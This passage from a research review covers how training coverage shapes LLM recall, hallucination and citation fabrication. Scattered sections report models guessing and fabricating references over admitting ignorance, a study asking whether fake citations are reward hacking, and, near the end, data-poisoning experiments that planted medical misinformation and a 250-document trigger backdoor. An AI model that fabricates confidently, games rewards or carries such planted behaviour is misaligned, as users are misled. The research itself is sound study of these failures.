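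Larger models also recall lesser-known papers. Among the references that SourceVerify confirmed, the median paper recalled by Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version and 589 for a fine-tuned variant of that larger model. Across ten dense models, the median fell as size grew (rank correlation −0.79). These medians are probably too high, because about 10% of the references had no clear match in OpenAlex and obscure works are the most likely to be missing.

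In a smaller experiment, Niimi (2025, *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models*) asked GPT-4.1 for five papers on each of twenty computer science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Among papers that existed, the reference's similarity to the true record rose with the logarithm of the paper's citation count (r = 0.75). The transition to closer matches was centred on roughly 90 citations, and above about 1,250 the model reproduced many records almost word for word. Titles and first authors became reliable at the lowest citation counts. Co-authors and journals improved only from about 1,000 citations, and accuracy on the year showed no relation to citations. Because the sample was small, the thresholds of 90 and 1,250 are approximate.

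High coverage did not always prevent errors. One of Niimi's references combined the author list of a paper on generative adversarial networks, which had 19,612 citations, with a title that sounds like a survey of the subject. Several famous papers on this topic have nearly identical titles, and two of them share a lead author. The error looks like interference between similar memories, though this case cannot show what happened inside the model.

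### How far the formula can be trusted

Smith and colleagues illustrate the long tail with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on school dropout prevention in rural areas. The formula, fitted only to dense models, predicts 0.91 and 0.56. However, across all 24 topics, the rank correlation between this model's quality and topic frequency was only 0.02. The team attributes this to a ceiling effect, where nearly all references are right whatever the topic. The low score on the rarest topic may therefore reflect that topic more than a general trend in this model, and it is based on at most ten references.

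The published estimate is that a model would need about 50 trillion parameters to reach a quality of 0.90 on the rarest topic, but the published coefficients give about 33 trillion. A quality of 0.90 requires the expression in brackets to equal 2.20, so log₁₀ P = (2.20 + 5.19 − 0.69) ÷ 1.48 = 4.52, where P is in billions of parameters. Rounding of the coefficients could move this result only to between 32 and 35 trillion, whereas changing the size coefficient alone by one standard error gives anything from 18 to 66 trillion. Both estimates also extend the curve far beyond the largest dense model tested, so the evidence supports no more precise an estimate than "tens of trillions".

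The number of published works is also an imperfect proxy for the amount of training text, because it depends on the words authors use. For example, "environmental science" has 248,000 works, while "climate change", a narrower subject, has 1.2 million. The number of works also determines how many right answers there are. For climate change, a model can name the ten papers it recalls best out of more than a million. For the rarest topic, it has to name either almost a third of all the works the catalogue lists on it or general papers about school dropout, which earn half credit. Some of the decline would therefore appear even if the model recalled every paper equally well. The half-credit rule cannot explain all of the decline, because the formula fitted almost as well when the team gave partly relevant works full credit (R² = 0.59).

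The design is correlational, and narrow topics may also be newer or have more of their literature in reports that databases index poorly. The experiments that removed documents from OLMo's training data make a causal effect of coverage plausible, but they don't show that it has the size given here. All topics were in English. Unlike most facts, references have a fixed format and many exact repetitions, and nobody has shown that the same coefficients apply to explanations, such as how a bed net works.

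Smith, who designed the study, co-founded SourceVerify and has a financial interest in it. To limit the conflict, the other four researchers checked the service on 288 references, and the team published the data for the open models. SourceVerify matched the reviewers' verdict 94% of the time and never accepted a reference they considered fake. All 17 disagreements were references to real papers that it failed to confirm, and each reference had at least one wrong detail. If such misses are more common for obscure papers, the study somewhat exaggerates the fall in quality on rare topics. The other experiments on references described here used different checkers, so the general pattern depends less on SourceVerify.

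### Predicting recall from the training text itself

In *Beyond Scaling*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) needed no stand-in because they searched the models' training data directly. They studied 24 models with 14 million to 176 billion parameters, 21 of them public and three they trained themselves. They tested the models on 12,671 simple facts, such as birthplaces and headquarters, using twenty wordings for each type of question.

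Their predictor, Size-dependent Mutual Information (SMI), starts from three numbers: the share of documents that mention the subject, P(s), the object, P(o), and both, P(s,o). From these they calculate:

I = P(s,o) × log₂[P(s,o) ÷ (P(s) × P(o))]

The fraction compares how often the two names appear together with how often they would do so by chance. Suppose they appear together in 10% of documents. If neither appears anywhere else, I is 0.1 × log₂ 10, or 0.33. If the subject appears in 20% of documents and the object in 40%, I is only 0.03, because each name has many other associations. The researchers take the logarithm of I, rescale it to run from 0 to 1, and call the result MI. They then adjust it for the number of parameters, Φ:

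SMI = MI^(1 + 1 ÷ log₂ Φ)

On Pythia-12B, an open model, a linear fit on the logarithm of joint mentions gave an R² of 0.60, against 0.853 for MI and 0.856 for SMI. For the fifth of facts with the fewest joint mentions, R² fell to 0.05 for the simple count but only to 0.76 for SMI. How exclusively two names appear together therefore seems to matter most for rare facts. A niche topic with distinctive names could be easier for a model to recall than you would expect from its document count.

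These R² values overstate how well the predictor works for single facts, because they describe averages over groups of facts with similar scores. For individual facts on the same model, the typical error in predicted accuracy was about 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.30 for the simple count. The adjustment for model size barely changes the score. With an MI of 0.5, SMI is 0.486 for the smallest model in the study and 0.491 for the largest. Jiang and colleagues fitted a separate line for each model, so their results show which facts a given model is likely to get right, but not how many more a larger one would. The formula based on published works estimates the effect of size, but uses a cruder measure of coverage.

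Two of the study's examples show how a simple count of passages can mislead. Only 172 passages in the data mention both the club Csepel SC and Budapest, but the model answered correctly 66% of the time when asked where the club has its headquarters. More than 3.7 million passages mention both Paris and Europe, but the model completed "Paris is located in" with "Europe" only 4% of the time. It tends to continue with "France", which is also true but counts as an error in this test.

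Even for facts with the highest SMI, predicted accuracy was only 53% to 63% in the largest model from each of four series. Jiang and colleagues see this as evidence that pretraining alone can achieve only so much. Part of the low accuracy comes from the test, which included odd wordings such as asking where someone's "cradle was". On birthplaces, one model's accuracy ranged from 19% to 28% depending on the wording. The public models are also several years old, so the figures are a poor guide to what current models can recall.

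### Common and rare topics within one field

Fields differ in how they publish and cite, which complicates comparisons between them. In *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication*, Linardon, Jarman and colleagues (2025) compared topics within one field, mental health. They had GPT-4o write two literature reviews, a general overview and one on digital treatments, for each of three disorders: major depressive disorder (extensively studied), binge eating disorder (less studied) and body dysmorphic disorder (least studied). They then searched for all 176 references by hand.

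| Disorder | References | Fabricated | Real, with no errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major depressive disorder | 68 | 4 (6%) | 41 (60%) |
| Binge eating disorder | 60 | 17 (28%) | 26 (43%) |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 48 | 14 (29%) | 10 (21%) |

The last column uses the counts in the article's main table, although the abstract gives a different number of correct references for body dysmorphic disorder (20). Fabrication was about equally common for the two less-studied disorders, but the share of fully correct references fell with each less-studied disorder. Counting only fabricated references would therefore miss part of the effect of coverage.

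Narrowing the question had a less consistent effect. For binge eating disorder, the share of fabricated references rose from 17% in the overview to 46% in the review of digital treatments, but for body dysmorphic disorder it fell from 32% to 24%. Each figure comes from a single text with 17 to 36 references, so a second run might have given different results. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (Naser, 2026) summarises an economics study by Buchanan and colleagues, which found that references became less reliable as prompts became more specialised.

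*GhostCite* (2026) asked 13 models for references in 40 subfields of computer science. The average share of invalid references ranged from 29% in computation and language to 80% in digital libraries. Subfield size does not fully explain the ranking, since the share was 57% in artificial intelligence, which has an enormous literature, and 32% in computational complexity. A few standard works may help a model more than a large but scattered literature does. In data structures, where only 30% of references were invalid, the valid reference models gave most often was the textbook *Introduction to Algorithms*. The comparison is noisy because each prompt included an example paper, and in artificial intelligence one model built most of its references from pieces of the examples.

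Within a topic, new papers have had less time to accumulate mentions. Naser asked ten models for either "recent and influential" or "seminal and foundational" references in four fields. The checker failed to confirm 74% of the recent references and 55% of the seminal ones, and every model did worse on the recent ones, by 12 to 24 percentage points. Some of the recent papers may have appeared after a model's training data ended, and coverage of the rest of the field would not have helped with those.

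## Why models guess instead of saying they do not know

A model that lacks a fact because of thin training coverage may still guess. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example from November 2025, when researchers asked three chat systems what PGGB stands for. ChatGPT answered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named an investment fund, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". A correct answer is the Production Guild of Great Britain, and "I don't know" would also have been acceptable. The paper attributes such guesses to both pretraining and evaluation. Pretraining makes some false statements unavoidable, even if the training text contains no errors. Developers then compare models by accuracy, which rewards guessing over admitting ignorance.

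### Judging statements and writing them

The argument about pretraining starts from the fact that any model that can write statements can also judge them. Take all the plausible statements on a subject and divide them into valid ones, V, and errors, E. Build a test by drawing half of the statements from the training text, which the theory assumes is free of errors, and half at random from E. Then use the model as a classifier: label a statement valid if the model gives it a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors, and otherwise label it an error. For any model:

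generation error ≥ 2 × classification error − |V| ÷ |E| − δ

Generation error is the probability that the model writes a false statement. δ measures miscalibration by comparing the share of the model's output that lies above the threshold with the share of the training text that does.

The factor of 2 appears whichever way the classifier goes wrong. False statements make up half of the test in equal shares, so each one accounts for 1 ÷ (2|E|) of it. When the classifier accepts a false statement, the model writes that statement with a probability above 1 ÷ |E|, which is more than twice its share of the test.

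Now suppose the classifier rejects true statements that make up 10% of the training text, and therefore 5% of the test. Statements below the threshold make up about the same share of a calibrated model's output as of the training text, which here is about 10%. True statements can account for very little of this 10%, because there are at most |V| of them and each has a probability of at most 1 ÷ |E|. The rest must be errors, so the model's error rate is again about twice the classifier's 5%.

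*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, gives two examples of models that never make errors, one that always writes "I don't know" and one that only repeats its error-free training documents. Both are consistent with the formula because they don't resemble the text they learned from, which makes δ large. Pretraining, however, pushes δ towards zero. If a model gave too little total probability to the statements above the threshold, scaling up all their probabilities would improve its predictions, and training would normally make that change.

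### Facts that appear once

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern. If the training text never gives a person's birthday, a classifier can do no better than chance at telling the right date from the 364 wrong ones. Its error is 50%, so the formula puts generation error close to 100% whenever the model names a date.

To estimate how often this happens, Kalai and colleagues use a method that goes back to Alan Turing. If a birdwatcher records 100 birds and 20 of them belong to species recorded only once, the chance that the next bird belongs to a new species is roughly 20%. In the same way, the share of training examples whose fact appears exactly once, called the singleton rate (sr), estimates how often a model will meet a question that its training text never answered. With N training examples and at least |E| wrong answers to each question, the following holds with a probability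 of at least 99%:

hallucination rate ≥ sr − 2 ÷ |E| − (35 + 6 ln N) ÷ √N − δ

If 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, a pretrained model should hallucinate on at least roughly 20% of birthdays. With perfect calibration, the full formula gives a minimum of 18% for 100 million training examples but only 8% for one million, because the third term, which is subtracted, is much larger for the smaller dataset.

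In the theory, a model can remember every fact it has seen, even those it saw only once, so the claim is not that models get the singletons themselves wrong. The article's supplement constructs a calibrated model that remembers all of these facts and guesses only on unseen ones, and its hallucination rate is almost exactly the singleton rate. Real models also forget much of what they see only once, which would add errors.

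Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship on simple models that predict each word from the one before it. They trained each model on 10,000 statements about films and varied how many facts appeared only once. As the singleton rate rose from 0% to 100%, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0% to 50%. The hallucination rate could stay below the singleton rate because the models also became less calibrated.

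The two researchers then deliberately miscalibrated models by repeating as little as 5% of the training examples. This cut hallucination by up to 40% without lowering accuracy, and the reduction was significant in six of eight configurations. Kalai and a co-author reviewed the paper for the journal, so the paper is not an entirely independent test of their theory.

### Which parts of an explanation resemble birthdays

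The singleton bound assumes that the right answer to one question gives no clue to the answer to another. This is true of dates, author names, paper titles, version numbers and many parameter values in technical explanations. Someone who understands hash tables still cannot work out that Hans Peter Luhn described the idea in 1953, or that Java's standard hash table grows when it is 75% full. Models usually get these facts right because many documents repeat them. The equivalent setting in an obscure software library may appear in only one document, so models are less likely to get it right.

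Unlike names and numbers, a mechanism can be inferred by a model that hasn't read a statement of it. For example, lookups slow down as a hash table fills because more keys land in the same slots, and a model can infer this from how the table works or from similar structures. The singleton bound doesn't apply to such statements. The more general formula still does, but its classification error can be small. We should therefore expect a model's explanation of a rare topic to get the mechanism right more often than the names and numbers around it. A model can still get a mechanism wrong if it has learned a wrong pattern or one too crude for the task. For instance, models have trouble counting letters because they process text in pieces longer than a letter.

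The singleton bound does not fully explain why models invent references. A published paper usually appears in many places, such as reference lists and the author's website, so references should rarely be singletons, yet models have often invented them. Kalai and colleagues suggest that neural networks store titles less well than databases do. This is plausible, but unlike the singleton bound, it gives no numerical prediction.

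### Objections to the theory

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, asked whether a model could avoid hallucination by giving up calibration. They found that calibration matters in Kalai and Santosh Vempala's earlier version of the theory only because it forces a model to produce statements that were not in its training data. Any model that produces such statements, calibrated or not, will very probably hallucinate, and a larger corpus does not remove the problem as long as the model keeps producing them.

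Their result assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be facts, where a "fact" is any statement that the source of the training text could produce. This assumption, which also limits the original theory, is reasonable for birthdays but clearly wrong for mechanisms, where a new statement can follow from known ones. The theory therefore does not show that a model must hallucinate whenever it says something new.

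Another objection is that unavoidable errors could still be extremely rare. *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) argues that enough good data and a suitable algorithm can make their probability as small as we like. This is compatible with the singleton bound, which is uninformative when every fact appears many times. The data fall short in the long tail, where a model can still avoid errors by abstaining. But according to *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026), it may then have to answer far fewer questions.

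These bounds apply to pretrained models. Later training could teach a model to abstain whenever it is unsure, and Kalai and colleagues think a good chat model should be poorly calibrated in their sense. They offer their argument about scoring to explain why models still guess after this training.

### How accuracy rewards guessing

Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used tests and found that only one, WildBench, gave any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even under WildBench's grading instructions, "I don't know" could score lower than an answer with factual errors.

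The effect appears in the results of two small OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% incorrectly, while GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% incorrectly and declined to answer the rest. o4-mini scores higher on accuracy, although it made nearly four times as many errors.

The traditional remedy is to deduct points for errors. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs L. A model with probability p of being right can expect p − L(1 − p) from answering, which is more than zero when p(1 + L) > L. It should therefore answer only if p exceeds a threshold t:

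t = L ÷ (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer gives a confidence threshold of 50%, 3 points gives 75%, and 9 points gives 90%. Giving t points for abstaining, where t is the threshold, and none for an error leads to the same decision. The right threshold depends on the use, since a wrong load limit for a lift does more harm than a wrong expansion of an acronym. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose "open rubrics", which state the scoring rule in the question.

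They tested this on SimpleQA with four models and a simple check against hallucination. The model answers twice, compares the answers and abstains if they disagree. The table shows the scores without and with this check, first as ordinary accuracy with no stated rule, then under a stated rule equivalent to a penalty of 1.

| Model | Accuracy, no check | Accuracy, with check | Penalty of 1, no check | Penalty of 1, with check |
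|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The check lowered every model's accuracy, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it, but it raised every model's score when the penalty applied. Telling the models the rule also helped. Grok 4 scored 0.22 when told, compared with 0.02 when the researchers applied the same penalty without telling it. With penalties of 3 and 9, however, all four models without the check scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered, even though the question stated the threshold.

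### Whether the scoring causes the guessing

The experiment shows that a stated penalty changes which method looks better, but not that accuracy scores made the models guess in the first place. Three of the four researchers work or have worked at OpenAI, which has some interest in attributing part of the problem to public tests. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) similarly argues that rewarding only correct outcomes in reinforcement learning teaches a model to answer even when it should decline.

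Naboulsi (2026), in *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, studied 12 open models at different stages of training for evidence that rewards cause fabrication. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% before post-training to 56.7% after. If rewards were the cause, Naboulsi expected the rise to be largest where the incentive to fabricate was strongest, but it was not. Models might also fabricate citations because they have learned to follow instructions, and so produce citations whenever someone asks for them. *Hallucination Across the Reasoning Lifecycle* (2026), a review, treats the effect of rewards as a hypothesis to be tested by randomly assigning rewards in experiments. The incentive to guess is real, but nobody has yet measured how much of the guessing it causes.

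Stating a threshold may not be enough to stop guessing either. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave similar rules to 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a threshold of 75%, they abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that allowed only an answer or "I abstain" raised this to 91%. Yet with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it.

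Training didn't fully solve this. Moon fine-tuned one of the models to follow stated thresholds of 50% and 90%. It answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at 30%, a more lenient threshold that was not in its training data. At 75% it answered 1% of questions, but over 93% when Moon also asked it to reply in a few words. A version trained on four thresholds answered less as the threshold rose, but the request for brevity had much the same effect. These are small models, and the larger ones in the SimpleQA experiment generally abstained more at higher thresholds.

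### Current scores on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, a test from the company Artificial Analysis, measures knowledge and guessing separately. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe the original 6,000 questions, which software wrote from authoritative sources on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and engineering. Models answer without search tools, and the instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident. The test reports three numbers:

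- Accuracy = correct answers ÷ all questions
- Net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions
- Hallucination rate = incorrect answers ÷ all questions the model did not get right

The net score subtracts 1 point for each wrong answer, so answering raises the expected score whenever the model is more than 50% likely to be right. The instructions don't include this threshold.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, the October 2026 version, removed questions that had become too easy. Claude Fable 5.2 leads with an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. It therefore answered about 12% of all questions wrongly. Since it did not answer 21% of the questions correctly, its hallucination rate is 12 ÷ 21, or about 57%. Even the most accurate model thus gives a wrong answer more often than not when it does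 not know the correct one.

Two Gemini 4 models, Carbon and Argon, have the lowest hallucination rates, at about 4%. Carbon's accuracy must be below about 66%, because otherwise its net score would be among the top three, which are all from versions of Fable 5.2. Carbon therefore answers fewer questions correctly than Fable, but it gives wrong answers to fewer than 4% of all questions. LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model that can store comparatively few facts, has the third-lowest rate, 8%.

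The next table compares Fable with three models from the first version of the test. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the published accuracy and the other scores. The last column leaves out questions that the model declined or answered only partly.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Hallucination rate | Net score | Correct share of right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 (2026, v1.1) | 79% | 12% | 57% | 67 | 87% |
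| Claude 4.1 Opus (2025) | 36% | 31% | 48% | 5 | 54% |
| GPT-5, high setting (2025) | 39% | 49% | 81% | −10 | 44% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku (2025) | 16% | 22% | 26% | −6 | 42% |

Claude 4.1 Opus had the best net score in November 2025, when only three of 36 models scored above zero. A model that refused every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Models have improved very quickly since then, and comparing scores from the two versions probably understates this progress because easy questions were removed.

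A low hallucination rate doesn't mean most of a model's answers are right. Haiku declined far more often than GPT-5, but about the same share of the answers they gave were wrong. Fable has a higher hallucination rate than Haiku, but its answers are much more reliable because it has much more factual knowledge. Fable's rate also covers only the questions it didn't answer correctly, which are probably among the hardest in the test.

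What a model knows and how readily it abstains can vary separately. What it can recall depends mainly on its size and on how well its training data covers the topic. How confident it must be before it answers depends largely on later training and on the prompt, and can change without changing what the model knows. For example, when Kalai and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to always make its best guess on SimpleQA, the share of questions it declined fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Correct answers rose only from 16.0% to 21.8%, while errors rose from 20.8% to 76.7%.

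### Whether a model can tell that it lacks a fact

Those figures also suggest that GPT-5-mini tended to decline questions it was more likely to get wrong. If its other answers stayed the same, it was right on only about 9% of the questions it had previously declined, compared with 43% of those it had answered, whereas random abstention would have given similar rates for both groups.

Researchers can also measure a model's confidence directly. In one method, P(True), they show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct and record the probability of "yes". For Moon's small models, this number was far too high to use without adjustment. After Moon adjusted it using questions with known answers, a program that released only answers above a 50% threshold let through 46% of them, and 71% of those were correct. When the same models were told to apply that threshold themselves and either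 answer or reply "I abstain", they answered only 7% of the questions. The models' probabilities therefore contained useful information about what they knew, but the models did not use it well when deciding whether to answer.

The adjustment did not always work on other questions. When Moon calibrated it on the TriviaQA question set and applied it to PopQA, whose subjects range from famous to obscure, the program did worse at a 75% threshold than it would have by abstaining every time. A confidence score that works on familiar topics may therefore be too high on rare ones. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) argues more generally that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive to abstain but doesn't ensure that it can accurately estimate its chance of being right.

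Other studies look at a model's hidden states, the numbers it calculates internally while processing text. *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model* (Suslov, 2026) reviews this work, including classifiers from 2023 that separated true from false statements with 71% to 83% accuracy. Such a classifier may only detect that some questions are hard for every model, so it doesn't prove that a model can detect gaps in its own knowledge.

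Suslov's experiment makes this explanation less likely. He fine-tuned a 0.6-billion-parameter model on some invented biographies and left out others, so neither group should have been harder in general. A classifier then used the model's hidden state at the end of each question to predict whether the model had been trained on all, some or none of the relevant biographies. It was right 67% to 69% of the time, where chance would be about a third. Its accuracy was lowest, at about 50%, on questions that mixed people from both groups. Technical explanations often mix familiar and unfamiliar facts too, and a model would need to detect each gap separately to leave out a doubtful date while keeping a mechanism it has learned.

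## When explanations of technical concepts follow common text instead of verified knowledge

A language model could repeat a falsehood that appears often in its training text, even if it declined every question the text does not answer. High accuracy on familiar topics does not rule this out, because a model that repeats the most common statement about a familiar topic will usually be right.

### Questions on which frequency and truth disagree

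Suppose the most common statement is true for 95 questions out of 100. A model that always gives the most common statement scores 95%. A model that has learned the true answers but gets a random 5% of questions wrong scores about the same. On the five questions where the common statement is false, the first model gets all of them wrong and the second gets nearly all of them right. A test needs questions of this kind to show whether a model has learned the true answers or just repeats common statements.

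A common statement about a technical concept can be a misconception, such as the claim that a p-value is the probability that the null hypothesis is true. It can be outdated, such as the claim in books printed before 1956 that humans have 48 chromosomes. It can also be true only for a different meaning of the term. In work on database transactions, "consistency" means that each transaction leaves the data obeying the database's rules. In the CAP theorem, which concerns distributed systems, it means that every read returns the latest write. An explanation of the theorem that used the first meaning would be wrong, even if it sounded plausible.

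The way models learn gives some reason to expect such errors. Badhe and colleagues point out that when a fact is rare, a model can often predict the text better by favoring a likely generic continuation over the true name. For a person born in eighteenth-century France, for example, "peasant" is a safer prediction than any particular identity. Common sampling settings can worsen the problem by discarding improbable continuations, which may include the correct one.

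### Popular misconceptions

Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans built the best-known test of this kind, TruthfulQA, in 2021. Its 817 questions invite answers based on common myths and misconceptions. *DISCO* (2025) cites a question about which company makes the objectively best razor a man can get. The question has no objective answer, but models often answered "Gillette", probably because of the company's advertising slogan. The original experiments tested models that are now obsolete. The best model was truthful on 58% of questions, compared with 94% for people, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

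In a revised version from 2025, the model chooses between the best correct answer and the best incorrect one, and recent models come close to the human score. However, *Judging by the Cover* (Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues, 2026) showed that a program can often pick out the correct answers without seeing the questions. A simple classifier given six surface features of each answer, such as its length and number of negations, labelled 68.9% of the answers correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Negation helped most, since the right reply to a question based on a myth is often some form of "no". The paper also cites a small language model that reached 83% after training on the answer options alone.

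Namjoo and colleagues then removed the answer pairs that most revealed which answer was correct. This cut the set from 790 pairs to 476 and brought the classifier close to chance. Other tests have the same weakness. In HaluEval, a set of questions with correct and hallucinated answers, the hallucinated answers average 11.2 words and the correct ones 2.3. A high score on either test may therefore reflect some sensitivity to style as well as truth. TruthfulQA has also been public for years, so training text now contains many corrections of its myths, and the myth may no longer be the most common statement.

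Outdated facts make such tests harder to maintain, and the TruthfulQA revision dropped some questions for this reason. An outdated answer can have two causes. If a fact changed after the training data ended, the model had no chance to learn the new version. Badhe and colleagues describe such errors in their survey. If the fact changed earlier, the new version is in the data, but older text may outnumber it, as in the chromosome example. Only the second case can show whether a model repeats the more common claim instead of the true one, so a test would have to record when each fact changed.

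### When a common concept displaces a rarer one

Training text can lead a model to a false answer even if every sentence in the text is true. *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that named Kim Jong Un when asked for a famous singer in North Korea, because the text associated with "North Korea" outweighed the word "singer".

To study this, they set up pairs of groups of true statements. The two groups share most of their wording and differ in a short distinguishing part, which determines the right answer. The common group has m statements and the rarer group has n. Overshadowing occurs when the model reads the distinguishing part of the rarer group but gives the common group's answer. They measure three quantities:

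- Relative popularity: P = m ÷ n
- Relative length: L = (shared tokens + distinguishing tokens) ÷ distinguishing tokens
- Relative hallucination rate: R = how often the common answer appears where the rarer one is right ÷ how often it appears where it is right

In the question about the singer, six shared tokens surround one distinguishing token, so L is 7.

Zhang and colleagues trained models from scratch on statements made of randomly chosen tokens, which let them control m and n exactly. They varied P from 2 to 100 and found:

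R = α × log(P ÷ P₀)

Here α and P₀ are constants fitted to the data. Each doubling of the imbalance raises R by the same amount, whether from 2:1 to 4:1 or from 50:1 to 100:1. R also rose with the logarithms of L and model size. They report that the same law held when they fine-tuned existing models on invented facts written in ordinary language. The law must eventually break down, because the rate of wrong answers cannot exceed 100%.

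The law concerns a ratio, so a concept's coverage alone does not predict these errors. A model can still confuse a concept covered in a thousand documents with a related one covered in a hundred thousand. Technical terms often differ from a more common term by one word. For instance, Welch's t-test compares two averages without assuming that the groups have equal variances, while the better-known Student's t-test assumes that they do. A model that listed equal variances among the assumptions of Welch's test would be making this kind of error. A similar error could occur when a term has two senses and only a word or two identifies the field. Applying the law to technical terms is an extrapolation, since the fine-tuning tasks concerned matters such as times, locations, negation and logic.

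The team also proposed a remedy that needs no further training. Their software hides individual words of the prompt to find those that barely affect the model's next-word probabilities, then increases the influence of these neglected words. This improved results by 27.9% on their own test and by 13.1% and 18.3% on two others. The neglected words must therefore have had some effect on the model's calculations, though too little to determine the answer.

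### Popularity as a shortcut in comparisons

Explanations often include comparisons, such as which of two algorithms is faster. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, studied comparisons with a definite answer, such as which of two rivers is longer. They tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters on ten attributes, including the height of buildings and the atomic number of elements. They asked each model to compare two items and, separately, to give the numerical value for each.

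The models' own numbers gave the right ranking considerably more often than their direct comparisons did, so the models had often stored the information they needed but did not use it. To see what they used instead, Lehmann and colleagues selected questions on which each of several cues pointed to the right answer exactly half the time. They then divided a model's accuracy when a cue pointed to the right answer by its accuracy when the cue pointed to the wrong one. For popularity, measured by page views, the ratio was about 1.1 to 1.25. A model that was 60% accurate when the less popular item was the right answer would therefore be 66% to 75% accurate when the more popular item was.

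The order of the two items mattered more than their popularity, almost twice as much for one small model. For the smallest models, a formula based only on popularity, order and word associations predicted the choice better than the models' own numbers did.

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied how models develop the shortcut of picking the more familiar name when comparing two entities. In the training data of the OLMo-2 models, France appears 211.5 million times and Brazil 67.3 million times, although Brazil is about fifteen times as large. A model using the shortcut will therefore say that France is larger. The shortcut is still reasonable for most pairs, because countries that appear more often tend to be larger (r = 0.62 on logarithmic scales).

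In one experiment, researchers trained models with 163 million parameters on ordinary text plus a small share of sentences that compared countries correctly. At each checkpoint, they tested which feature best predicted the model's choices. Early in training, the best predictor was how often each country's name had appeared so far. Later it was the name's position in the question, and finally the true values. The models never reached this last phase when comparison sentences made up 0.01% of the data or less, but at 0.1% they began to reach it at around 2,500 steps.

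When the team selected text so that all countries appeared about equally often, the early preference for frequent names became much weaker. This is good evidence that the imbalance causes the preference in small models, though selecting different text may have changed other things too. In the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, trained on ordinary text without added comparisons, frequency was the best predictor of the model's answers at the first public checkpoint in 15 of 18 versions of the task. These included eight of the nine versions that asked for the smaller item, where the more frequent name is usually wrong, so the model was following frequency and had not simply learned part of the task.

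### False text planted in training data

Someone can also create the imbalance on purpose. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), Alber and colleagues replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training set with medical misinformation. The resulting models were more likely to produce harmful medical statements, yet scored as well as unaltered models on standard medical tests.

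The tiny percentage is a little misleading, because 0.001% of a 100-billion-token corpus is a million tokens, or about 2,000 short articles. On a niche subject, this could easily exceed all the genuine text.

In October 2025, Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 planted documents affected models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters about equally, although the larger ones had trained on far more clean text. The documents taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase that hardly any other text used, so nothing in the training data competed with them. The experiment shows that a small, fixed number of documents can establish a behaviour when they have no competition, but not that 250 documents could overturn a fact that thousands of others state correctly. Niche technical topics fall between these two cases because they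 have only a few correct documents.

### Errors measured in explanations

Studies of real explanations usually count errors without establishing where they come from. *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?* (Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch, 2025) examined GPT-4's feedback on a mock exam in introductory statistics at the University of Munich. Seventy students answered up to 38 questions each. GPT-4 received the question, the correct solution, the scoring guidelines and the student's answer, then explained what was right or wrong in the answer.

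About 7% of the 2,389 pieces of feedback contained errors, ranging from small technical inaccuracies to misleading explanations of a concept. Each student received 34 pieces of feedback on average, so a typical student would have seen two or three with errors. The researchers counted anything that might confuse a first-year student, which raises the figure. But only one of them screened all the feedback, and a second checked only the errors the first had flagged, so they may have missed some. The model dates from June 2023, and current models would probably do better. Low training data coverage is an unlikely cause of these errors, because many textbooks explain introductory statistics and the model was given the correct solution.

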